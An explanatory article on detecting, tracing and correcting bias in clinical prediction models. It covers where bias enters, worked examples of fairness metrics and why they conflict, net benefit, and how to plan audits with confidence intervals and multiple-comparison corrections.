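# Detecting, tracing and correcting bias in clinical AI models

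## What bias in a clinical AI model is, and where it comes from

A clinical AI model is software that takes information about a patient and returns an estimate that staff use in deciding on care, such as the chance of sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection) in the next few hours, or whether a mole looks malignant. One sepsis model comes from Epic Systems, an American company that sells electronic health records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports that 731 hospitals were running the newer version of that model in August 2025.

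Bias in a clinical AI model is a systematic difference between patient groups, either in the model's errors or in the care its output leads to, that the groups' medical needs do not justify. A model can be biased even if it performs well on average. A group is any set of patients who share a recorded characteristic, such as sex, race, age, insurance or hospital site, or a combination of these. Research has concentrated on a few of these characteristics. Of the 467 studies that Liu, Ning and colleagues (2025) reviewed in *A scoping review and evidence gap analysis of clinical AI fairness*, 56% looked at race or ethnicity, 52% at sex or gender and 30% at age, and far fewer looked at any other characteristic.

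### From inputs to the bedside

*Predicting and Responding to Clinical Deterioration in Hospitalized Patients* (Holdsworth, Kling and colleagues, 2021) describes a model that a Stanford hospital planned to use to identify patients who are getting worse. Every 15 minutes, the software reads the latest values of 31 physiological measures from each patient's electronic record. These are the model's inputs, also called features. The model is a logistic regression, which multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into an estimate of risk. Developers train the model by adjusting the weights until its estimates fit what happened to past patients, according to their records. The recorded outcome that the model is trained to predict is called the label. Here, it is any of four events: transfer to intensive care, a resuscitation call, a call to the hospital's rapid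 response team, or death.

The model gives each patient a score between 0 and 100, and the hospital chooses a threshold above which the software flags the patient. The Stanford team tested the model on 6,232 hospital stays, of which 152 involved an unplanned transfer to intensive care or a rapid response call. They wanted 6 to 18 hours' warning, since a shorter one leaves little time to act. The AUC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who deteriorates gets a higher score than one who does not, was 0.70. An AUC of 0.5 would be guessing and 1 would be perfect. At the team's chosen threshold of 65, the sensitivity (the share of deteriorating patients whom the model flags) and the positive predictive value (the share of flagged patients who do deteriorate) were both 20%. If both figures count hospital stays, the model flagged about 30 of the 152, missed about 120, and raised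 roughly 120 false alarms.

A flag affects a patient's care only if someone responds to it. Under the Stanford plan, doctors, and later nurses too, get an icon in the patient list, a banner in the chart and an alert on the phone. They examine the patient, then hold a short meeting to agree on the likely cause, any change in treatment and what to do if the patient gets worse. A patient who scores 60 isn't flagged, so the model prompts none of these steps, however ill the patient is. The model's errors therefore matter because they change who gets this care, and the question about bias is which patients they affect.

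### A gap is not yet a bias

Suppose the hospital splits its figures by sex and finds that the model flags 24% of the men who deteriorate and 16% of the women who do. This difference of eight percentage points is a gap, the term for any difference between two groups on a stated measure. Whether the gap is a bias depends on its cause.

*Unequal Treatment* (2003), a report by a committee of the US Institute of Medicine, defined a disparity as a racial or ethnic difference in the quality of care that is not due to access, clinical need, patients' preferences or the appropriateness of treatment. Preferences count only if the patient had a full and accurate understanding of the options. The exemption for access is harder to apply to a model's errors. People without insurance may see doctors less often and have less complete medical records, and a model trained on those records may underestimate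 how ill they are. That error is a bias, because having less access to care does not reduce their need for it.

Comparing people at the same level of risk is one way to give "justified by need" a precise meaning. In *Measuring disparate impact in human and machine decisions*, Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2026) estimate each person's risk from all the information available, compare decisions across groups among people of equal estimated risk, and then work out how far the result would shift if the risk estimates were wrong. Their data are police stops in New York, not patients. Officers frisked stopped Black and Hispanic pedestrians 13 to 14 percentage points more often than White ones. Adjusting for everything on the officers' forms, including "furtive movements", shrank the gap to 3 or 4 points. Adjusting only for the estimated chance of carrying a weapon widened the raw gap to about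 15 points, because the White pedestrians whom police stopped were on average more likely to be armed. So a raw gap can understate a bias as well as overstate it, and an analyst who adjusts for every available variable may hide the bias. A hospital analyst who controlled for the number of past clinic visits could make the same mistake.

The sepsis model shows how hard the judgement can be. Wong and colleagues found that its performance in each group closely followed how common sepsis was in that group. At MetroHealth, a safety-net hospital in Cleveland, their counts work out at 1.3% of visits by Black patients and 2.3% of visits by White patients. Sepsis may really be rarer among Black patients there, or staff may investigate them less readily. The study's definition of sepsis requires that someone took a culture and gave antibiotics, so less investigation would mean fewer recorded cases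 and make the disease appear rarer. More records of the same kind would not show which explanation is right.

### Where bias enters

*Bias Mitigation Across the Healthcare Artificial Intelligence Lifecycle* (Tseng, Holbrook and colleagues, 2026) points out that bias can arise at every stage from collecting data to using the model on patients. Identifying the stage matters because a fix at one stage may not correct bias that arose at another.

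The most familiar source of bias is training data that underrepresents some patients. Collections of skin photographs contain too few images of dark skin, and Liu and colleagues write that models trained on them diagnose darker-skinned patients less accurately.

Adding more patients to the data will not help, though, if the measurements are less accurate for some of them. For example, pulse oximetry, which estimates blood oxygen by shining light through a finger, can be less accurate on darker skin. Sometimes a measurement is accurate but means different things in different patients. The MELD score, which helps to decide who gets a liver transplant, uses blood creatinine as a sign of failing kidneys. Women typically have less creatinine than men, so the same reading can mean worse kidney function in a woman. Because MELD applies the same standard to both sexes, it underestimates kidney problems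 in women and lowers their chance of a transplant.

The choice of outcome can also introduce bias. *Biased Algorithms Are Easier to Fix Than Biased People* (Mullainathan, 2019) describes a widely used algorithm for allotting extra care that used health spending to measure sickness. It understated the needs of Black patients because less is spent on them than on other patients who are equally sick. This is label bias, which occurs when the label represents the real medical outcome less accurately for one group than for another. The Stanford model may also have this problem, because two of the four events in its label, intensive care transfers and rapid response calls, depend on staff decisions. If a patient gets worse but recovers without staff escalating their care, they are recorded as having been fine.

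Training can also add bias. Developers usually train a model to minimise its average error over all patients, which gives larger groups more influence on the result. Tseng and colleagues list one study of 109,490 people at a single US medical centre, of whom 86.3% were White and 13.7% were Black. In data like these, a given improvement for every White patient changes the average about six times as much as the same improvement for every Black patient. Training can therefore keep a pattern that makes predictions slightly better for most patients but worse for the minority, even if nobody intended it.

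The next source of bias is the threshold, and the groups it affects may be whole hospitals. Wong and colleagues found that the score at which the sepsis model caught 60% of cases was 14 at the University of Michigan, 29 at Oregon Health & Science University, 35 at MetroHealth and 37 at Emory Healthcare, even though each health system had first tuned the model on its own past patients. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold, it would have missed more of its septic patients. Within one hospital, a single threshold can also miss more patients in one group if they tend to score lower than equally ill patients in other groups.

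Finally, staff may respond differently to the same output depending on the patient. *Evaluation of Provider Clinical Decision Support System Adoption Rates* (Viswanadham, Jones and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2.8 million computer alerts in primary care in New York. Clinicians acted on about 15% of them. Differences by race faded once the analysis adjusted for the alert and the clinician who saw it, but a small difference by sex remained, with the odds of action about 6% lower for female patients. The alerts patients received differed more. Relative to preventive care alerts, medication alerts came up less than half as often for Black patients as for White patients, and women were about twelve times as likely as men to have a screening alert. Breast and cervical screening may account for much of that difference between women and men, which would make it a gap rather than a bias.

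### Is a model easier to put right than a person?

Although bias can enter an algorithm at all these points, some scholars think a biased algorithm is easier to fix than a biased person. The computer scientist Jon Kleinberg, the economists Jens Ludwig and Sendhil Mullainathan and the lawyer Cass Sunstein made this argument in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms*. Mullainathan then made it in a newspaper article that compared two studies.

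For the older study, Mullainathan and the economist Marianne Bertrand made up résumés, gave half of them distinctively Black names, faxed them to employers and waited months for calls. Résumés with white names got 50% more calls for interviews. The result did not show which firms were at fault, and nobody knew how to change them. The newer study, on health spending, was statistical. Mullainathan likens it to showing the algorithm several hundred thousand patients, one after another, and recording what it would do for each.

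The argument that bias is easier to detect and correct in an algorithm than in a person has three parts. First, an investigator can change one entry in a patient's record, rerun the model and see whether the score changes, which nobody can do with a doctor. Second, developers must specify exactly what the model is to predict, so investigators can find a poor choice. *Algorithms as Discrimination Detectors* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2020) builds on the point that algorithms require far more specificity than human decisions usually do. Third, software can be updated. Mullainathan and colleagues and the manufacturer each built a prototype that would remove the bias, whereas training people out of implicit bias appears to have a modest effect at best.

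Two studies that share an author are weak evidence for a general rule. Altering inputs is also a limited test because, as Jung and colleagues note, models in medicine rarely take race as an input. If a model doesn't use race as an input, changing a patient's race doesn't change the output, so a biased model can pass. Researchers found the bias in the spending case because they could compare patients' scores with how sick the patients were. That comparison requires a measure of sickness other than the label. If the only available measure is itself skewed, much of the advantage of studying models rather than people disappears.

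The argument also depends on developers storing the data used to build and test a model, and on a well-funded regulator with trained auditors being able to examine them. Mullainathan partly spells out these conditions, and judged in 2019 that the United States had no such regulation. That same month, Axios' *A tug-of-war over biased AI* (2019) reported that companies were tightening access to their algorithms, citing intellectual property.

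What a hospital can do about bias depends on its access to the model and the data behind it. *Validation of a Proprietary Deterioration Index Model and Performance in Hospitalized Adults* reports that hundreds of hospitals had adopted Epic's deterioration model, but the company did not report its performance by race, ethnicity, age or sex. A hospital that keeps the model's scores and its patients' outcomes can measure this itself. To find out why performance differs between groups, it also needs the model's inputs and often the training data. Removing the difference requires someone with the authority to change the model, and that authority is usually split between the hospital and the vendor. Stanford chose its own threshold, and Epic lets hospitals tune the newer sepsis model on local records, but a customer can seldom choose a different label.

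Abeba Birhane, then at University College Dublin, raised a more basic objection. She told Axios that bias is not a problem "we can solve with maths", and that developers should first ask whether a tool is necessary. Her objection is stronger against a model that rations care, where somebody must first decide what counts as need, than against a deterioration alert, since few people doubt that hospitals should look for patients who are getting worse. Mullainathan partly agrees, conceding that better algorithms will not remove the structural bias in a society.

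### What would count as traced, and as fixed

A bias is traceable if an auditor can name its source and correctly predict how the gap will change when only that source changes. For example, if the auditor attributes the gap to scarce data, that explanation is wrong unless adding patients from the under-represented group narrows the gap more than adding the same number of other patients does.

A bias is fixable if a correction (any change to the data, label, training, score or threshold) narrows the gap between groups by an amount set in advance, in patients whose data were not used to design the correction. The correction has to benefit the worse-served group, because making the model worse for everyone else, known as levelling down, also narrows the gap. The improvement should then hold at another hospital and carry through to the care patients receive.

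Few studies have tested either claim in this way. Liu and colleagues found that 267 of their 467 studies tried to reduce a bias after identifying it, but that the causes mostly remained unclear. All 467 used past records. Tseng and colleagues graded 16 studies of correction methods published up to October 2024. Eleven offered preliminary technical evidence, five had some clinical validation, and none had tested a correction in a working clinic. Several of the 16 were not about patient groups. Mullainathan may still be right about the comparison with people, but the evidence that bias in models is easy to repair comes almost entirely from stored data.

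### The order of work

An audit is a planned check of a model or dataset for gaps and their likely sources. The auditor first chooses the error that matters most, which for the Stanford model is probably a missed deterioration, and compares its rate between groups. They then consider whether a difference in medical need, or in how staff record the outcome, could account for the gap. If the gap still looks like a bias, they trace it to the data, the label, an input, the training or the threshold before correcting it. Finally, they retest the model on new patients, ideally in an external validation, which uses an institution or dataset that had no part in building the model.

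The order matters because a correction can appear to work without fixing the cause of the bias. In the hypothetical gap between men and women, lowering the threshold for women would raise the share of ill women the model catches and close the measured gap. If the cause were an input that means something different in women, the model would still rank women's risk poorly, and the extra flags would go to healthy women as well as ill ones. If the cause were a faulty label, the retest would use the same label, and the correction would appear to have worked.

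After the retest, the hospital keeps monitoring the model because patients, staff habits and software all change. Epic released a new sepsis model in 2022, and a hospital that switched to it had to start measuring again.

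## Choosing error measures for a clinical decision

The same predictions can look fair on one error measure and unfair on another, so the result of an audit can depend on which measure the auditor picks. In an invented example, a model gives every patient in two groups of 1,000 a score of 0.6, 0.2 or 0.05. The scores are perfectly calibrated in both groups, so 60% of the patients who score 0.6 have the outcome, as do 20% of those who score 0.2 and 5% of those who score 0.05.

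| Score | Group A: patients | Group A: with the outcome | Group B: patients | Group B: with the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 200 | 120 | 80 | 48 |
| 0.2 | 300 | 60 | 220 | 44 |
| 0.05 | 500 | 25 | 700 | 35 |
| Total | 1,000 | 205 | 1,000 | 127 |

The outcome is more common in group A (20.5%) than in group B (12.7%). We assume for now that the records are right and that this difference is real.

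### The measures in each group

The hospital sets a threshold of 0.5, so it flags only the patients who score 0.6. Flagged patients are true positives (TP) if they have the outcome and false positives (FP) if they don't. Unflagged patients are false negatives (FN) if they have the outcome and true negatives (TN) if they don't.

| Measure | Formula | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | (TP + FP) / all patients | 200/1,000 = 20% | 80/1,000 = 8% |
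| Sensitivity | TP / (TP + FN) | 120/205 = 59% | 48/127 = 38% |
| False positive rate | FP / (FP + TN) | 80/795 = 10% | 32/873 = 4% |
| Positive predictive value (PPV) | TP / (TP + FP) | 120/200 = 60% | 48/80 = 60% |
| AUC | correctly ranked pairs / all pairs | 0.81 | 0.77 |

A doctor can trust a flag equally in either group, because 60% of flagged patients in each have the outcome. But the model is much more likely to miss patients with the outcome in group B than in group A. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) explains that sensitivity is calculated among patients who have the outcome, which is unknown when the model makes its prediction, whereas PPV is calculated among patients the model has flagged.

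To calculate a group's AUC, the auditor pairs each patient in the group who has the outcome with each who does not, then finds the share of pairs in which the model gives the patient with the outcome the higher score, counting a tie as half. In group A, the total is about 132,000 of 163,000 pairs, an AUC of about 0.81.

A model is calibrated in a group if, among the group's patients with a predicted risk of s, the share who have the outcome is also s. An auditor can check this by plotting observed against predicted risk for each group, or more crudely by dividing the number of cases observed by the number predicted. Van Calster and colleagues did the cruder check for ADNEX, a model that estimates the chance that an ovarian tumour is malignant, in 894 women who were due for surgery. They found 23% more cancers than the model had predicted. A ratio of 1 would not have proved the model calibrated,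 since overestimates for some women can cancel out underestimates for others.

### Criteria built on the measures

Each measure becomes a fairness criterion if it has to be equal across groups. Demographic parity, also called statistical parity, requires the model to flag the same share of each group. The example fails, at 20% and 8%. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016) introduced two criteria that take the outcome into account. Equal opportunity requires equal sensitivity, and equalized odds requires both equal sensitivity and an equal false positive rate. The example fails these too. It passes predictive parity, which requires equal PPV. It also passes sufficiency, which requires that patients with the same score have the same chance of the outcome whichever group they belong to:

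P(outcome | score = s, group A) = P(outcome | score = s, group B), for every score s

Calibration in both groups guarantees sufficiency, but a model can satisfy sufficiency without being calibrated. For example, if a model gave every patient a score equal to half their true risk, patients with the same score would have the same risk in either group, but the scores would understate that risk.

Papers name these measures inconsistently. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, uses "calibration" for what is called sufficiency here. Chakradeo, Huynh and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating fairness aspects of clinical prediction models*, define "predictive rate parity" as equality of both PPV and negative predictive value, which is the share of unflagged patients who are free of the outcome. The example narrowly fails that version, at 89% and 91%. Chakradeo and colleagues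 advise clinicians to check which quantity a study compared rather than rely on the name.

Sufficiency does not guarantee predictive parity either. If the hospital lowered its threshold to 0.1, it would also flag the patients who score 0.2, and they would make up a larger share of the flagged patients in group B than in group A. PPV would then be 36% in A and 31% in B, although the risk at each score would be unchanged. The 2017 version of *Fair prediction with disparate impact* corrects the 2016 version, in which Chouldechova treated predictive parity as a consequence of calibration.

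### Why the criteria conflict

The conflict became widely known through COMPAS, a commercial score that estimates whether a criminal defendant will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as White ones to get a high-risk rating. Northpointe, the company that developed COMPAS, replied that a high-risk rating was right about equally often for both groups. Chouldechova showed that both could be true, because the recorded reoffending rates differed: 51% among the Black defendants and 39% among the White ones. For any model that sorts people into flagged and unflagged, with p as the share of the group who have the outcome,

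false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × sensitivity

In the formula, sensitivity times p gives the true positives as a share of the group. Multiplying by (1 − PPV)/PPV gives the false positives as a share of the group, and dividing by 1 − p expresses them as a share of the patients without the outcome. In the example, a PPV of 60% means two false positives for every three true positives in both groups. Group A has 26 patients with the outcome for every 100 without it, and group B has 15. If both groups had the same PPV and sensitivity, their false positive rates would have to differ in the ratio 26 to 15.

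At about the same time, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result that needs no threshold. They asked for three things: calibration in each group, the same average score in both groups among people who have the outcome, and the same average score in both groups among people who don't. In a calibrated group, the scores add up to the number of people with the outcome. If x is the average score of those who have it and y the average of those who don't, then px + (1 − p)y = p, which rearranges to

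y/(1 − x) = p/(1 − p)

If x and y are the same in both groups, p must be the same too, unless x is 1 and y is 0. In the example, the average score for patients who have the outcome is 0.42 in A and 0.31 in B. For patients who don't, it is 0.15 in A and 0.10 in B.

The proof leaves two exceptions, perfect prediction and equal outcome rates across groups. Equal outcome rates make it possible to meet all three conditions but do not ensure it. The easy way to meet them in that case is to give everyone the same score, which would be useless to a hospital. Relaxing the conditions slightly does not help, because Kleinberg and colleagues also showed that a model can come close to meeting all three only if it is close to one of the exceptions. *Algorithmic Fairness and Statistical Discrimination* (2022) points out a further exception to Chouldechova's result, a model that makes no false positives.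 Such a model has a PPV of 100% and a false positive rate of zero in every group, however common the outcome is. A screening model will not qualify, because catching disease means allowing some false alarms.

*Fairness Metrics* (2020) notes that sensitivity and PPV can still both be equal across groups with different outcome rates, provided the false positive rates are allowed to differ. If the model in the example reached 59% sensitivity in group B while keeping its PPV at 60%, the false positive rate there would be 5.7%, compared with 10.1% in group A. Few hospitals would object to that difference. But the model would need better information about group B's patients to achieve this, because flagging more of them using the present scores would lower the PPV.

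### What the decision requires

A model can rarely satisfy every criterion, so the auditor has to choose based on what happens to a patient after the model flags them. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) suggests that equal false negative rates may matter most for a screening test that leads to a second look. It prioritizes calibration for a score that a doctor reads against a single threshold.

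UTICalc estimates a feverish young child's risk of a urinary tract infection, and its main danger is a missed diagnosis. If the risk is 2% or more, it recommends taking urine through a catheter, which is uncomfortable. *A Decision-Theoretic Perspective on Fairness in Clinical Predictive Models* (Anderson, Shaikh and colleagues, 2026) compares a version that used race as an input with a later one that did not. The difference in sensitivity between Black children and other children fell from 0.44 in the older version to 0.14 in the newer one. In modelled decisions on 292 test cases, the newer version added a catheter recommendation for 27 Black children and removed it for 7. Among the other children, it added the recommendation for 8 and removed it for 35.

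They then estimated what would happen to each child after the decision and gave each result a value between 0 and 1. The average value barely changed, from 0.9504 to 0.9499, and the difference between the groups did not change significantly. Anderson and colleagues conclude that fairer predictions need not produce fairer outcomes. The principle is sound, but this is weak evidence for it. They based the values on medical bills, so a missed infection costs about as much as another emergency visit and some antibiotics, and the child's pain and any lasting damage are left out. The sample is also small for comparing groups.

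Suppose a care-management programme, which gives extra support to people with complex needs, has only 280 places and uses the model in the example to allot them. Giving the places to the patients who score 0.6 reaches 168 people who have the outcome. Demographic parity would require 140 places for each group, so the programme would have to replace 60 patients from A who score 0.6 with 60 from B who score 0.2, and would reach only 144. An auditor needs both PPV, which measures how well the programme uses its places, and sensitivity, which measures how likely a patient in need is to get one.

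False positives matter more when the treatment itself can do harm. Surgeons can use the ADNEX model to choose between conservative and advanced surgery, and a false positive means an advanced operation for a benign tumour. Van Calster and colleagues show that a surgeon who chooses a risk threshold of t is treating the harm of an unnecessary operation as t/(1 − t) times the benefit of a necessary one. The commonly recommended threshold of 10% means accepting up to nine unnecessary operations for each cancer treated. At that threshold, the model flagged 414 women with cancer and missed 20, and it also flagged 164 women without cancer. Clinicians from different countries proposed thresholds ranging from 5% to 40%.

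Calibration matters a great deal for treatment decisions. If a model reports half the true risk for one group, a hospital that treats patients at a reported risk of 10% will unintentionally apply a stricter standard to that group, whose patients will go untreated until their true risk reaches 20%.

### Net benefit

Net benefit uses the same weighing of errors to put true and false positives on one scale. For N patients and a threshold of t,

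net benefit = TP/N − FP/N × t/(1 − t)

A model is worth using if its net benefit is higher than both treating everyone and treating no one. At a threshold of 0.5, one false positive cancels one true positive, so the model in the example has a net benefit of 40 per 1,000 patients in group A and 16 per 1,000 in group B.

It would be a mistake to read that difference as unfairness to B, where fewer people have the outcome and there is less to gain. Benitez-Aurioles, Joules and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding algorithmic fairness for clinical prediction in terms of subgroup net benefit*, point out that if no one gets treatment, net benefit is zero in every group, however many people in each fall ill. They propose a version that includes this burden:

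subgroup net benefit = 1 − p + λ × net benefit

λ is the share of the harm that treatment prevents, and a subgroup net benefit of 1 means that the group carries no burden from the disease. If treatment prevents half the harm in the example, the model raises subgroup net benefit from 0.795 to 0.815 in group A and from 0.873 to 0.881 in group B. Group B is worse served when judged by sensitivity, but group A is worse off and gains more from the model when judged by subgroup net benefit. Sensitivity measures an ill patient's chance of being detected, while subgroup net benefit describes the health of the whole group, so an auditor should state which of these the hospital is trying to make more equal.

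Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues tried the measure on a model that refers people at risk of type 2 diabetes to a lifestyle programme, using data on 477,558 people in UK Biobank, a large research database. With no programme, white participants scored 9,801 out of 10,000 and Asian participants 9,380. A model that used ethnicity as an input raised these scores to 9,808 and 9,435, narrowing the gap by 48. A model without ethnicity underestimated risk in Asian participants and benefited them less. The team also simulated treating 5% of people at random. This narrowed the original gap by 25, but by harming both groups, which is called levelling down. Demographic parity, equal opportunity and equalized odds would not have revealed the harm, because random treatment satisfies all three.

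A second model, for lung cancer screening, considers a hospital that can scan only 3% of people. The hospital could choose thresholds that favoured either the population as a whole or the most deprived fifth. The choice changed the overall benefit by at most 0.8 per 10,000, but it changed the benefit to the most deprived fifth by 4.2. In this case, favouring the most deprived people reduced the benefit to others very little. These figures depend on assumed values for the threshold and for λ, which the hospital must be able to defend.

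### Measures that need no threshold

Some hospitals use scores to rank patients without setting a threshold. Ghazalbash, Zargoush and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible AI for Predicting Delayed Hospital Discharge Among Older Adults*, predicted which older patients in Ontario would stay in hospital after they no longer needed acute care. Because staff would use the scores to decide whom to help first, the team compared groups only on measures that don't require a threshold, including AUC and calibration error.

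Comparing the AUC of each group has two weaknesses. AUC depends only on the order of scores within the group, so if a model divided every score in group B by 100, B's AUC would stay the same even though no one in B would be flagged. It also ranks patients only against others in their own group, whereas patients from all groups compete for the same help. Ghazalbash and colleagues therefore added the cross-group AUC, which is the probability that a patient with the outcome in one group outscores a patient without it in the other. In the running example, a group A patient with the outcome outscores a group B patient without it 87% of the time. With the groups swapped, the figure is 70%. The ordinary AUCs are much closer, at 0.81 and 0.77. The cross-group difference arises even though the scores are perfectly calibrated.

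A model can have similar AUCs in two groups but different error rates. *Dynamic Prediction of Emergency Department Admissions Using Explainable Artificial Intelligence* reports an AUC of 0.81 both for patients aged 65 and over and for younger patients, although 56% of the older patients and 31% of the younger ones were admitted. Because the admission rates differ so much, Chouldechova's formula implies that PPV, sensitivity and the false positive rate cannot all match between the two groups at any useful threshold.

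### A review of 63 metrics

Matos, Van Calster and colleagues (2026) searched the literature on clinical prediction for every fairness metric and found 63 in 42 publications (*Critical appraisal of fairness metrics for artificial intelligence-based clinical prediction models*). Only 19 of these were designed for health care, and only one, subgroup net benefit, measures whether a model leads to better decisions. Thirty-three of the metrics that measure performance or flagging rates depend on a threshold, which researchers often choose without a clinical reason.

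Matos and colleagues found many definitions vague or overlapping. Studies seldom gave confidence intervals and usually examined one characteristic at a time, which can miss a problem that particularly affects, say, older Black women. The reviewers also question pursuing equal numbers for their own sake. The difference between AUCs of 0.90 and 0.80 is the same as between 0.70 and 0.60, but the consequences for patients may be quite different. The reviewers would rather set a minimum acceptable performance for every group.

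They recommend comparing AUC, as long as it is accompanied by a measure of calibration, and subgroup net benefit where there is a clear clinical case for it. They also recommend a conditional form of demographic parity, which compares the share flagged among patients who are alike in legitimate respects, such as their other illnesses. They are more cautious about equal opportunity and predictive parity. They advise against equalized odds because it is unclear how to combine its two error rates into one figure, and against comparing overall accuracy because it treats all errors alike. Accuracy would be misleading in the running example, where it is 83.5% in group A and 88.9% in group B even though the model misses more of the people who are ill in group B.

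These verdicts rest on the reviewers' judgement, without simulations or new data, and they are not entirely consistent. The review rejects the cross-group AUC because it hasn't been validated in health care, but recommends subgroup net benefit even though it says that measure also needs further testing. The exception is defensible because no other metric in the catalogue accounts for the harm an error does to the patient.

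Forty-eight of the 63 metrics compare the model's output with the recorded outcome, so they depend on that record being correct. If the outcome is a poor proxy for need, as health spending was in the algorithm for allocating extra care, a model can score well on all 48 and still be biased. Matos and colleagues suggest that a metric that doesn't use the outcome, such as demographic parity, might have exposed that problem before the algorithm came into use. But such a metric would also flag a perfect model as biased whenever one group really is sicker than another.

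## Collecting group data and judging uncertainty

To compare a model's errors between groups, an audit needs records that correctly identify each patient's group, and enough patients in each group. Hospital data often meet neither condition. If a group is small or badly recorded, the audit can miss a bias or find one that doesn't exist, whichever measure it uses.

### Planning the audit

The auditor writes the plan before seeing any results. It specifies the groups, the measures and a tolerance, which is the largest gap the hospital will accept without further investigation. In the running example, the hospital might set the tolerance for sensitivity at five percentage points. An auditor who makes these choices after seeing the results can easily, without meaning to, choose the comparison that makes the model look best.

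The test set should contain the kind of patients on whom the hospital will use the model, scored at the point in their care when staff would see the score. It should not include anyone whose records helped to train the model. The simplest way to build such a set is to take every eligible patient over a fixed period. Patients with incomplete records may differ from the rest, so dropping them could make the set less representative.

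The auditor then calculates each measure for each group at the threshold in use, with a margin of uncertainty. *KAISEN* (Roy, Girmachew and Chavan, 2026) describes an audit program that first counts the patients in each group and marks any group below a minimum size as untested. Marking a small group is better than leaving it out, because readers may assume that a missing group had no problem.

### How much of a gap could be chance

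Group B's sensitivity of 38% comes from only 127 patients with the outcome. Another 127 patients from the same population would probably give a slightly different figure. A 95% confidence interval describes this uncertainty. If auditors drew many samples and calculated an interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true sensitivity. The simplest version, the Wald interval, is

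p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

where p is the observed sensitivity and n is the number of patients with the outcome. For group B the margin is about 8 points, so the interval runs from 29% to 46%. The 873 patients without the outcome do nothing to narrow it. If group B had 100 patients instead of 1,000, about 13 would have the outcome, and the margin would be about 26 points.

The margin for a gap combines the uncertainty in both groups:

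1.96 × √(p_A(1 − p_A)/n_A + p_B(1 − p_B)/n_B)

In the example, the gap in sensitivity is 21 points and the margin is 11, so the interval runs from 10 to 32 points, entirely beyond the five-point tolerance. With a tenth as many patients in each group and the same sensitivities, the margin would be 34 points. An auditor would then report "no significant gap", although the interval would run from a 13-point advantage for group B to a 55-point disadvantage. To conclude that the gap is acceptably small, the auditor needs an interval that lies entirely within the tolerance.

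Wald intervals are unreliable in small groups. In simulations from *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (2026), they contained the true value close to the intended 95% of the time only when groups had at least about 200 patients. If a group has five patients with the outcome and the model flags all five, the Wald formula gives a sensitivity of 100% with no margin of error. The Wilson interval, which works better for small numbers, gives a range of 57% to 100%.

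For more complicated measures, auditors often use the bootstrap. They draw patients at random from the test set, putting each one back before the next draw, until the new sample is as large as the original. They recalculate the measure, repeat the process perhaps 1,000 times, and take the middle 95% of the results as the interval. *One Size Fits None* (2025) reports these intervals for a model that predicts death, and they are wide for many of the smaller groups. The bootstrap gives no useful interval for the group with five out of five, because every new sample also gives 100%. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) also warns against relying on the bootstrap in extremely small samples.

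### Too few patients, too many comparisons

An auditor can work out in advance how large a gap the test set is able to reveal. Roy and colleagues calculate the gap that a test would detect 80% of the time:

minimum detectable gap = 2.8 × √(2p(1 − p)/n)

Here n is the number of patients with the outcome in the smallest group. With 127 such patients and a sensitivity near 38%, the smallest detectable gap is about 17 percentage points. To detect a five-point gap, the auditor would need about 1,500 patients with the outcome in each group. For group B, that means testing nearly 12,000 people.

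Few audits come near that. Roy and colleagues ran theirs on invented patients, covering 16 diseases, and half of their groups had 308 test patients or fewer. The largest gap in sensitivity or false positive rate between age groups averaged 11 percentage points and was not statistically significant for any disease. But the smallest age group had only about 30 patients with the outcome, so the test could reliably detect only gaps of 33 percentage points or more. The result is therefore not evidence that the model worked equally well at all ages. Real data have the same problem. *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* compares two types of model, but only 57 of its 156 patient groups were large enough for the comparison.

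An audit can also raise a false alarm by reporting a gap that doesn't exist. Auditors usually call a gap significant if its p-value, the probability of seeing a gap at least that large when no real gap exists, is below 5%. At that threshold, an auditor who makes 20 independent comparisons when no real gaps exist has a 64% chance of finding at least one "significant" result.

Two common corrections begin by ranking the p-values from smallest to largest. The Holm–Bonferroni method keeps the chance of even one false alarm below 5%. For 20 comparisons, it requires the smallest p-value to be below 0.05/20, the next below 0.05/19 and so on, stopping at the first failure. The Benjamini–Hochberg method is more lenient, because it limits the expected share of false alarms among the gaps reported. It finds the largest k for which the kth p-value is no more than k × 0.05/20, and reports the first k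 gaps. Benjamini–Hochberg seems better suited to a first audit, where a false alarm leads to some extra checking and a missed gap may harm patients. Either method makes real gaps harder to detect, which is a good reason to keep the list of main comparisons short.

### Missing and wrongly recorded race

These calculations assume that the hospital knows which group each patient belongs to. For *Error Rates in Race and Ethnicity Designation Across Large Pediatric Health Systems* (2024), Freed, Bogan and colleagues asked 4,333 parents in Michigan for their child's race and compared the answers with the medical record. The answers matched the record exactly for 41% to 78% of children, depending on the health system. The systems offered between 6 and 49 racial categories, and after the team merged these into five or six, the match rose to between 79% and 88%. Race was missing for 2% to 10% of children.

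At least 97% of children recorded as Black were Black according to their parents, but the records identified only 71% to 91% of the children whose parents called them Black. In the system with the lowest figure, parents described 265 children as Black, but the record listed 38 of them as "other" and 16 as White, and left race blank for 22. An audit using that hospital's records would leave these children out of the Black group, and their care may differ from that of the children recorded correctly.

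Even random errors matter, because they mix the groups together. If staff recorded 15% of the patients in each group of the running example as belonging to the other group, the measured sensitivities would be 56% and 42%, and the gap would shrink from 21 points to 14. Errors that vary between hospitals are harder to allow for. *Race and Ethnicity Misclassification in Hospital Discharge Data* reports that in Florida, wrongly recorded race made little difference to most groups' statewide rates of severe childbirth complications, but appeared to make the rates within individual hospitals too low, especially for Hispanic women. A hospital therefore can't use statewide figures to judge whether its own records are accurate.

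Merging categories makes groups larger but hides differences within them. "Asian" may combine people with quite different diets, languages and disease risks, and "other" may combine people who have little in common.

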